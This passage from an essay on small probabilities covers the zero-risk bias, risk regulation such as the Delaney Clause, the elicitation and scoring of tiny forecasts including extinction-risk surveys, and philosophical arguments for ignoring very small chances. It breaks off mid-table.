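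Suppose a player with wealth W values money in proportion to its amount, and values it at nothing after death. Removing the only bullet raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, so the most the player would pay, x, satisfies W − x = 5/6 × W, which makes x one sixth of their wealth. Going from four bullets to three raises the chance from 2/6 to 3/6, so x satisfies 3/6 × (W − x) = 2/6 × W, which makes x one third of their wealth. Under the standard theory, the player should therefore pay twice as much in the case where most people would pay less.

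The roulette question is a thought experiment, and surveys about real dangers have had mixed results. Horowitz and Carson (1993), in *Baseline Risk and Preference for Reductions in Risk-to-Life*, found a case in which people preferred to reduce the risk that was higher to begin with, as the standard theory predicts. Respondents' answers also reflected their views about how well government could reduce each risk. If people don't generally favour reducing low risks, the appeal of removing the only bullet probably comes from reducing the risk to zero.

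### The price of the last five injuries

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, tested this with household chemicals. Interviewers at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, showed more than 1,500 people a realistic bottle of either a $10 insecticide or a $2 toilet bowl cleaner. Each product caused two kinds of injury, such as skin poisoning and inhalation poisoning, with 15 injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles. People said how much more they would pay for safer versions.

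The table shows the average value of each successive cut of five injuries of both kinds per 10,000 bottles.

| Injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Cleaner, no young children | Cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

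The last cut in risk was worth four to eleven times as much to people as the middle cut, although both prevented the same number of injuries. At most 11% of people in any group valued the middle cut more.

The weighting curve explains only part of this. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for losses makes the last cut worth about 1.6 times as much as the middle one, and Prelec's makes it worth about four times as much. Both formulas also imply that the middle cut should be worth more than the first, but people valued it only about a third as much. They may have been willing to pay roughly the same amount for any "safer" bottle, however much safer it was, and more for a completely safe one. The answers were also hypothetical, and a rate such as 5 in 10,000 is harder to understand than zero.

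### Certainty about one kind of harm

In some of the questions, the insecticide eliminated one kind of injury but did not reduce the other. Households without young children would pay $2.05 for an insecticide that caused no inhalation poisonings but still caused 15 skin poisonings per 10,000 bottles. They would pay only $1.37 for one that caused five of each, even though it would prevent 20 injuries instead of 15.

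Pseudo-certainty is Kahneman and Tversky's term for treating an outcome as certain when it is certain only within one part of a problem. Suppose a house faces ten separate hazards, including fire, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying it this year. A policy that covers only fire removes the risk of an uninsured fire but lowers the total risk of an uninsured loss only from about 1% to 0.9%. An insurer could truthfully describe the policy as full protection against fire or as reducing the risk of an uninsured loss by a tenth, and the first description would probably sell more policies.

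### Insurance that might not pay

Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, measured how much less people would pay for insurance that might not cover a loss. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1-in-200 yearly chance of burning down. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for full insurance. For a policy with a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay after a fire, the median fell to $500. The insurer would not pay if a random number matched the last two digits of the student's Social Security number.

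Someone with a logarithmic utility function who would pay $700 for a policy that always pays should pay $693 for one that almost always does. Wakker and colleagues tried 20 utility functions, some with extreme risk aversion, and none justified a discount above 1.4%. The students wanted 29% off, which put their price below the policy's fair price of about $619, even though they would pay more than the fair price of $625 for a policy that always paid. Professional money managers wanted 25% off when asked a similar question about an international investment.

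Incomplete cover does not fully explain the students' dislike. In another survey, 57 MBA students priced two policies with the same expected payout. One was certain to pay 99% of any claim, and the other had a 99% chance of paying a claim in full. The median student would pay 95% of the ordinary price for the first and 50% for the second.

Wakker and colleagues attribute the discount to probability weighting. With the imperfect policy, the chance of an uninsured fire is 1 in 20,000. Prelec's curve gives this chance almost a quarter of the weight of the 1-in-200 chance of any fire, which implies a discount of 23%. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses implies only about 4%, so weighting can explain the result only if the curve is very steep near zero and people combine the chances of fire and non-payment. If they weigh the 1% chance of non-payment by itself, even Prelec's curve implies a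 discount of only 7%. Some students may also have distrusted a company that offered such a strange contract.

Any real insurance policy might not pay out, because the insurer can go bankrupt, dispute the claim or rely on an exclusion. Wakker and colleagues argue that insurers make payment seem certain ("pseudo-certainty") by leaving this risk out of their marketing. Burglar alarms, medical check-ups and new tires also reduce a danger without removing it, so people may undervalue them for the same reason they dislike a policy with a stated chance of not paying.

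### Choosing which deaths to prevent

A household that overpays for certainty mostly harms itself. A government that does so may let more people die. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, sent a questionnaire to legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on waste policy. It described two cities where leaking landfills would cause 8 and 4 cases of cancer a year, and three ways to spend a limited budget. Half the respondents ranked these options:

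| Option | Cases left in the larger city | Cases left in the smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up both sites partially | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's site completely | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city's site | 3 | 3 | 6 |

For half of the respondents, the complete cleanup prevented the fewest cases of the three options, yet 42% of this group did not rank it last. That figure overstates how many people insist on zero risk, because only 11% ranked the complete cleanup first, and some of the other 31% may have answered carelessly. For the other half of the respondents, all three options prevented six cases, and 18% ranked the complete cleanup first.

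Fairness probably doesn't explain the preference for the complete cleanup. The larger city had twice as many people, so residents of both cities began with the same risk, and the complete cleanup left their risks more unequal than the other options did. Economists and waste experts showed the bias least often. Baron and colleagues suggest that this bias may help explain why Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, required complete cleanups at some sites when the money could have done more good elsewhere.

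The loss can be much larger than one case in six. Suppose 1 million people face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death from one hazard and a 1-in-100 risk from another. A budget can either remove the smaller risk or cut the larger one by a tenth.

| Use of the budget | Expected deaths from the smaller risk | Expected deaths from the larger risk | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
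| Remove the smaller risk | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Cut the larger risk by a tenth | 100 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

If people weigh each hazard separately, Prelec's curve makes removing the smaller risk seem more than five times as valuable as cutting the larger one. With Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, the cut still seems more valuable, but only by about 1.5 to 1, even though it reduces risk 10 times as much. People can avoid this distortion by adding the two risks together. The total is 1.01%, and the budget can lower it to 1.00% by removing the smaller risk or to 0.91% by cutting the larger one. Anyone who prefers a lower chance of death will choose 0.91%, whatever the shape of their weighting curve.

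### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 the US Congress wrote a zero-risk rule into food law. The rule, known as the Delaney Clause, barred regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. It also applied to some pesticide residues in processed food. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the clause came to cover more residues, even though its wording stayed the same.

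Such a rule is probably popular because it prevents new risks. When Viscusi and colleagues offered people a discount on a product that caused one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles, 62% to 77% refused to buy it at any price.

But banning a small new risk can keep a larger old one in place. Suppose an older pesticide, approved before anyone tested it properly, carries a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, and a new one that would replace it carries a risk of 1 in 10 million. Rejecting the new pesticide would leave consumers with 100 times the risk. The Environmental Protection Agency tried in 1988 to exempt pesticides with trivial cancer risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the Delaney Clause allowed no such exception.

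The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause. Regulators must now find a "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm, counting exposure from food, drinking water and household use together. They normally add a tenfold margin of safety for children. For substances that cause cancer, the standard has in practice usually meant a lifetime risk of no more than about 1 in 1 million.

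The Delaney Clause still covers other food additives and colourings. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism that causes cancer in the rats does not occur in humans.

### When zero is worth more

Eliminating a danger can bring benefits that a large reduction does not. After health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, countries could stop vaccinating against it. A 99% reduction would have prevented most of the same deaths, but countries would have had to keep vaccinating indefinitely. If a partly cleaned waste site needs $200,000 of monitoring every year, a complete cleanup saves future monitoring costs with a present value of about $5 million at an interest rate of 4%, in addition to any illness it prevents.

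A ban is also easier to enforce than a limit, because an inspector only has to show that the substance is present and doesn't have to argue about the dose or the harm it does. And removing the substance protects people even if regulators estimate the risk at 1 in 1 million when it is really 1 in 1,000.

Removing a risk completely also brings peace of mind. Viscusi and colleagues note that someone with a completely safe product can stop worrying about it and stop thinking about how to use it safely. But this probably doesn't explain most of what people in their study would pay. A bottle that can still cause one kind of injury needs careful handling, so if peace of mind were the main reason, people would have paid extra to remove both kinds together. Households without young children would pay $2.05 to remove inhalation poisonings from the insecticide, $1.85 to remove skin poisonings, and $3.78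 to remove both, slightly less than the sum. None of the four groups would pay significantly more to remove both risks than the sum of what they would pay to remove each one.

These benefits have to be large to justify giving up a bigger reduction in risk. In the example with 1 million people, removing the smaller risk prevents 900 fewer deaths than reducing the larger one. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the savings on monitoring, enforcement and worry would have to total $9 billion, or $9,000 per person.

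## How well can anyone estimate a probability below one percent?

A regulator who limits a pesticide to a 1-in-1-million risk of cancer can start from animal tests. Nobody has comparable data on human extinction, so researchers ask people to estimate its probability. In one survey, changing the form of the question changed the typical answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

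In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Bridget Williams and the institute report that it also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. The graduates' median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's experts and its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

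The institute then surveyed the same graduates again, but first showed them a list of about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then gave their estimates by filling in X in the phrase "1 in X". Their median became 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, which were lower than their earlier medians by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

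The new form differed from the old one in at least two ways, its "1 in X" format and its examples, and either could explain the drop. A percentage format encourages answers between 1 and 99, and 1 in 15 million is awkward to write as 0.0000067%. With "1 in X", people are more likely to use the large round numbers they know from lotteries. The examples also suggest how low a sensible answer might go. The same people answered both times, and being asked again may have led them to think their first answers were too high.

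An experiment could separate the two main causes by having four groups answer in either percentages or "1 in X", with or without examples. No published study appears to have done this. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a smaller variation in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute cut the lowest probabilities from its list of examples, several people chose the lowest one that remained. The examples therefore affect people's answers, but this doesn't show how much of the original drop they caused.

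Karger suggests that the respondents who gave those answers may be badly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often such events happen, or may simply want to say that the risk is very low. If they simply mean that the risk is very low, "1 in 30 million" expresses an attitude more than an estimate, and the earlier 2% may have done the same. To show how loosely people use such numbers, Karger cites Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

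Small numbers can lower people's estimates in other settings too. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) re-examined experiments in which people thought an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate path to it. They found that a small group who gave extremely low answers produced much of the effect. A small group can't explain the median of 1 in 15 million in the extinction survey, because at least half of the answers were that low or lower.

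Neither pair of medians is easy to defend. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or about 1 in 13 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Such an impact might not kill everyone, but a total risk of 1 in 15 million still leaves very little for war, disease or any new technology. A 5% chance over the same period is about 1 in 1,500 a year. Humanity is unlikely to have survived for some 300,000 years at that rate, so anyone who gives that answer presumably thinks most of the danger is new.

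By September 2024 the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably shift less than the graduates' did, since many of the experts had already settled on a view and superforecasters often work with probabilities. But even a much smaller shift could lower their estimates substantially. If the second form reduced the experts' 6% estimate for extinction from any cause by a factor of 750 instead of 750,000, their new estimate would be about 1 in 12,500.

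Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed below 1 in 1 million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger did not know whether the method helps on average. Early results from an experiment led by Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov, with only a few hundred people, suggested that some ways of asking produce better answers.

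### Why errors near zero run upward

The average of people's estimates can be too high even if none of them tends to exaggerate. Error can move an estimate of 50% equally far up or down, but it can raise an estimate of 0.1% by several percentage points and lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Suppose a very large group of forecasters all start from the true probability. Each makes a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and anyone who would have given a negative number answers zero. A simulation of this group would give the following averages:

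| True probability | Average estimate | Average divided by truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1.08% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.45% | 4.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.40% | 40 |

The last two averages are almost the same, although one event is ten times as likely as the other. Below a certain probability, the average depends mostly on the size of people's errors and very little on how likely the event is.

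Forecasters who never answer zero have a similar problem. If their errors are multiplicative, a typical estimate might be ten times too high or ten times too low, and the high estimates raise the average far more than the low ones reduce it. If the base-10 logarithm of the error is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average estimate is about 14 times the true probability, so a group judging a 1-in-1-million risk would average about 1 in 71,000.

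The median is exactly right in both examples, which is a good reason to report it. But the graduates' 5% was a median, so lopsided errors of this kind can't explain it. If 5% is too high, something must have raised most of the graduates' estimates.

People may overestimate very small probabilities because they are drawn to more familiar numbers. A contributor to the online discussion *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* argues that people who believe a probability is 0.000001% will often say 0.001%. The contributor thinks people make the opposite mistake much less often, because hardly anyone thinks about events as unlikely as 0.000001%. Taking the median forecast limits the effect of a few people who go too low, but the median will still be too high if most people go too high.

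The best-known evidence of such a pull comes from a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The fact that estimates cannot fall below zero could explain only the overestimates. Both errors would occur if people had a rough idea of each death toll and moved their estimates towards a typical one. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, likewise attribute both the bias and the inconsistency of people's judgments to noise in mental computation.

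If beliefs follow the log-odds formula, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a pull towards even chances, people will put the chance of a 1-in-1-million event at about 1 in 12,000.

Lichtenstein and colleagues reported a second bias, in which people exaggerated the frequency of some causes of death compared with equally common ones. They seemed to exaggerate dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, the most. Pachur re-examines that claim in *The perception of dramatic risks* and concludes that the media are biased towards dramatic deaths but people's minds are not. The dispute is over which rare causes people overestimate most, and it doesn't affect the finding that people overestimate rare causes in general.

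### What a clean record can show

A forecaster who gives 1,000 different events a 0.1% chance each should see about one of them happen. If none does, the forecasts might be right, or they might be several times too high or too low. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If an outcome occurs in none of 1,000 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an occurrence, and showing that it is below 1 in 1 million takes about 3 million. The cases also have to be independent, so a thousand people's forecasts of the same war count as only one case.

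The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had known outcomes by the institute's first review. Even if all 38 had been about rare events and none of those events had happened, the results would have ruled out only rates above about 8%.

The usual scoring rules make the problem worse. Many tournaments use the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Another common rule takes the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both.

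| Forecast | Squared rule, no event | Squared rule, event | Logarithmic rule, no event | Logarithmic rule, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.0010 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

Suppose each of 1,000 events has a true chance of 0.1%, and a forecaster says 0.01% for all of them. Under the squared rule, this tenfold error raises the forecaster's expected total penalty by 0.0008 points. Saying 60% for a single event with a 50% chance raises it by 0.01 points, about 12 times as much. A forecaster who wants to win a tournament scored this way has little reason to spend effort on telling 0.1% from 0.01%.

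The logarithmic rule penalizes the mistake adequately, but only once an event happens. In 37% of such runs of 1,000 questions, no event happens, and the forecaster who said 0.01% scores better than one who correctly said 0.1%. Similarly, individual forecasters in the institute's review failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

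Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb had complained that tournaments can't measure the danger of extreme events. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, replied with Lu and Mellers (2022) that they were never meant to, since they were designed for intelligence analysts and needed questions that would resolve quickly. They add that the two programmes make different trade-offs, because Taleb wants warnings of systemic risk even if that means many false alarms.

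Forecasts of uncommon events can be tested over longer periods if such events have happened before. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts of up to 25 years made in 1988 and 1997. They found that specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did.

Karger proposes practising on questions whose answers researchers already know, such as the chance that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone. This avoids the 3/n limit, because an event that is very rare for one person happens regularly in a country of several hundred million. Researchers could then ask gradually harder questions, such as ones about lightning deaths 50 years from now. Skill at such questions might not carry over to extinction, for which there is no record, but if someone is wrong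 by a factor of 100 about lightning, there is little reason to trust them to be precise about anything rarer.

Another approach is to pay people for predicting what a group of good forecasters will say, which avoids waiting until 2100 to score their answers. Karger and co-authors divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-term questions. Those paid to match superforecasters did about as well as those paid for accuracy, and both did better than people with no incentive. But if superforecasters overstate tiny probabilities, this method rewards people for copying the mistake.

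### Why long shots stay expensive

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to correct one another. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens within a year and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 3 cents, most people would naturally read the price as a chance of about 3%.

A prediction market's price is often a poor estimate of the probability of a very unlikely event. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the event happens trades at 3 cents, but the true chance is 0.1%. A trader who knows this can bet against the event for 97 cents and expect to get back 99.9 cents, a return of about 3%. If a government bond pays 4% over the same year, the trader does better to buy the bond, which leaves the price uncorrected.

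The cost of tying up money therefore gives traders little reason to push a price below a certain level. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar a year from now is worth about 96 cents today, so a one-year contract that pays a dollar if an impossible event happens can stay at nearly 4 cents. The figure is about 1 cent for a three-month contract and 32 cents for a ten-year one. A market can remove this cost by paying interest on the money it holds, but traders still face fees and the risk that the operator fails or rules the wrong way on a disputed outcome. Even without these problems, prices that move in whole cents can't show the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%.

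These costs explain why nobody pushes the price down, but someone still has to be willing to pay 3 cents. People who overweight small chances of a gain, as the students who priced gambles did, would be likely buyers. Economists have found the same pattern at racetracks, where bets on outsiders lose more on average than bets on favourites. They call it the favourite–longshot bias.

Nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the contract is worthless to a selfish buyer however likely extinction is. Forecasting sites that award points instead of money have the same problem. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports a commenter's complaints about extinction questions on one such site, Metaculus. The commenter said that forecasters had no incentive to do well on these questions, and that some joked about answering low because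 nobody would score them if everyone died. The commenter also thought that one of their own comments had arguably shifted the community's estimates by about 10%.

### When the unlikely thing happens

Skilled forecasters also give probabilities that later look much too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Experts gave 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also lists three tests of language models on which scores rose faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

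| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The olympiad result alone is weak evidence of miscalibration. Someone who correctly gives each of 38 independent events a 2.3% chance has a 59% chance of seeing at least one happen. The four AI results together are harder to attribute to chance. Assuming independence, the combination had about a 1-in-32,000 chance by the superforecasters' figures and about a 1-in-500 chance by the experts'. The results weren't independent, since one misjudgment about the speed of AI progress would be enough to make all four forecasts too low. In that case, though, the superforecasters were too confident in a single view of that speed.

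Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not slow to expect change in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. These errors therefore have no common direction, unlike those that come from noise near zero. They arise when a forecaster has a clear but mistaken picture of how the world works.

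The institute found no consistent relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the error on the olympiad question is no basis for adjusting anyone's estimate of extinction risk. It does show that a careful group can set a small probability too low.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some small probabilities come from a calculation and not from anyone's intuition. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg imagine a report which concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report can only give the probability of X if A is true, written P(X | A). The probability that matters is

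P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument looks solid, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying those two chances adds one in a million to the risk. The total is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

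To judge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues divide them into a background theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. An argument is sound only if all three hold up:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

With values of 99.9%, 99% and 95%, for example, the chance of a flaw is about 6%.

Ord and colleagues support their figures with rough evidence from other fields. One statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give. Risk analysts are probably more careful, so Ord and colleagues suggest a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. Fifty such calculations would contain at least one mistake about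 5% of the time. Some mistakes also stay hidden for years. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard library went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. But if the argument gives a risk of one in a billion, doubt raises the estimate, because nearly any value of P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is higher than that. Doubt would lower the estimate if the argument were that a catastrophe is almost certain.

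The weak point is P(X | not A), which the report does not give and nobody can measure. The next table keeps the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 and changes only P(X | not A).

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

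The choice depends on what a reasonable person would have believed without the report and on what counts as a flaw. Most rounding errors don't change a conclusion, so someone who counts every error as a flaw should use a high chance of a flaw and a very low chance of catastrophe given one. Combining the rate of all errors with the chance of catastrophe given only the worst ones would exaggerate the risk.

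Particle colliders are the main test case in *Probing the Improbable*, because some people feared that they could create something that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the safety argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the total would be 10⁻¹². That is still tiny, but it is 10²⁸ times the physicist's figure. Further calculation within the same argument could lower the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure, but it would not reduce the actual risk.

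A second, independent argument helps much more. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example of the one-in-a-billion report, the total probability would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion. This works only if the arguments really are independent, since two calculations that rely on the same theory can fail together.

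The same reasoning applies to the surveyed graduates, although they gave no arguments. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million, but would put it at 1% if their reasons were mistaken. To be consistent, they must put the chance that their reasons are mistaken below 1 in 300,000. Few people could claim that much confidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Someone who says 2% doesn't need to be that confident, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong would barely change the figure, but that doesn't make 2% more accurate.

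## When is it reasonable to ignore a small probability?

Someone who trusts an estimate of 1 in 1 million still has to decide whether to act on it. A de minimis threshold is a probability below which a rule or regulator permits people to ignore a risk. Unlike the threshold of concern, which describes what many insurance buyers do, a de minimis threshold needs a justification. One possible justification is that the time and money saved by ignoring a risk are worth more than the expected loss. Some philosophers go further and argue that people should ignore a small enough probability, however large the loss.

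### Buffon's cutoff

The French naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 that a reasonable person can ignore any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Buffon started from mortality tables, which put the odds against a 56-year-old man dying within 24 hours at 10,189 to 1. A healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying today, so Buffon concluded that nobody needs to worry about anything equally unlikely.

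In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, Gibbon agreed that people ignore such odds, but called their courage "the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether ticket holders would feel at ease if a public lottery with 10,000 tickets were about to select one of them for immediate death.

Buffon's example also depends on considering only a single day. If the odds are the same every day, the man has a 3.5% chance of dying within a year. He can reasonably ignore the risk when he plans his afternoon, but not when he decides whether to write a will.

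### The St Petersburg game

Buffon wanted a cutoff partly to solve a puzzle that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had raised in 1713. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …,

which grows without limit. Someone who follows expected value should therefore pay any price to play, despite a 75% chance of winning no more than $4.

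With a cutoff, the game is worth about $1 for each flip that still counts. Buffon's cutoff makes it worth $13. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) lists two other cutoffs. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, which gives $17, and the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, which gives $50.

Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility also gives a modest price, about $21 for a player with $1 million. But the puzzle remains if the prizes double in utility instead of money. So a general solution has to cap the utility of an outcome, ignore some small probabilities, or change the theory in some other way.

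People who play the game seem to ignore much larger probabilities than Buffon did. Neugebauer, in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, offered people versions capped at different numbers of flips. They would pay the same for every version that allowed more than six flips, so Neugebauer concluded that they ignored outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. But each extra flip adds very little to the expected value, and some players may not have bothered to work it out.

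### Two modern defences

The philosopher Nicholas Smith (2014) argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that rational choice can't require infinite precision. He therefore proposes that every decision has some probability threshold below which a person may rationally ignore an outcome. The threshold can differ between decisions, so his proposal doesn't require ignoring half a million one-in-a-million dangers that someone faces together.

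Smith's principle permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person could accept it and still pay a fortune for the St Petersburg game. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) makes the stronger claim that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. Otherwise, Monton argues, they will sometimes make choices that needlessly give them a high probability of ending up poor and close to death.

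People have limited attention, which justifies a different kind of cutoff: they can ignore risks below a certain probability, but that probability should be lower when the stakes are higher. A household deciding whether to look into insurance, for example, would use a lower cutoff for a larger possible loss. A government that values each life at $10 million should be willing to spend up to $1 million to prevent a disaster that would kill 1 million people, even if the chance of it is only 1 in 10 million.

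### One in a million

In a book published in 1713, the mathematician James Bernoulli wanted public authorities to decide how probable something must be before it is treated as certain. He suggested that magistrates might set the threshold at 99/100 or 999/1,000, so that judges would have a fixed standard and could not favour one side.

Modern regulators have adopted similar standards. In the United States, the usual limit on the lifetime cancer risk from pesticide residues is about 1 in 1 million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a 1-in-1-million risk of death per year as a guide to what is broadly acceptable. The British figure is far less strict, because it amounts to about 1 in 12,500 over an 80-year life.

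These thresholds apply to each person's risk, so they don't show how many people will die. If 10,000 people face a lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million, the expected number of deaths is 0.01, and at $10 million per death it is worth spending only up to $100,000 to remove the risk. If 340 million people face it, 340 deaths are expected, and removing the risk is worth up to $3.4 billion. A regulator who ignores a risk this small saves effort when few people face it, but may allow hundreds of avoidable deaths when hundreds of millions do.

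### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Suppose a household faces 1,000 independent hazards, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss this year. Buffon's cutoff allows it to ignore every one of them. But the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

and the expected loss is $10,000.

A single hazard can also seem negligible when it is divided into short periods. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of fire is about 1 in 365,000 per day, so a household that ignored risks that small and decided about insurance one day at a time would never buy any. The danger is the same either way, so whether the household ignores it shouldn't depend on whether the risk is stated per day or per year.

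Pruss (2022) suggests applying the cutoff to policies instead of single choices. For example, a 1-in-4-million chance of dying on a car trip becomes 1% over 40,000 trips, so a driver should choose a lifelong policy on seat belts. This deals with risks that one person faces repeatedly, but not with small risks spread across many people.

To illustrate the problem, Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air to entertain a crowd. If each of 100,000 people has a 1-in-125,000 chance of being hit, there is an 80% chance that the bullet hits someone. Yet everyone who ignores the risk to themselves should welcome the shot, because they enjoy a moment of excitement and treat their own chance of being hit as zero.

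Ignoring a small chance of helping can be equally disastrous. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth and 100,000 independent defence systems each have a 1-in-20,000 chance of stopping it. Using them all gives a 99.3% chance of success, but if every operator ignores their own small chance, no system is used and the asteroid hits.

The operators could instead consider the chance that the group succeeds. But then what one operator should do depends on how many others have the same choice, even if they can't influence each other. A lone operator with a 1-in-20,000 chance of saving everyone should still do nothing.

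### Repairing the cutoff

Kosonen examines several more careful versions of the idea, including these:

| Version | Rule | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
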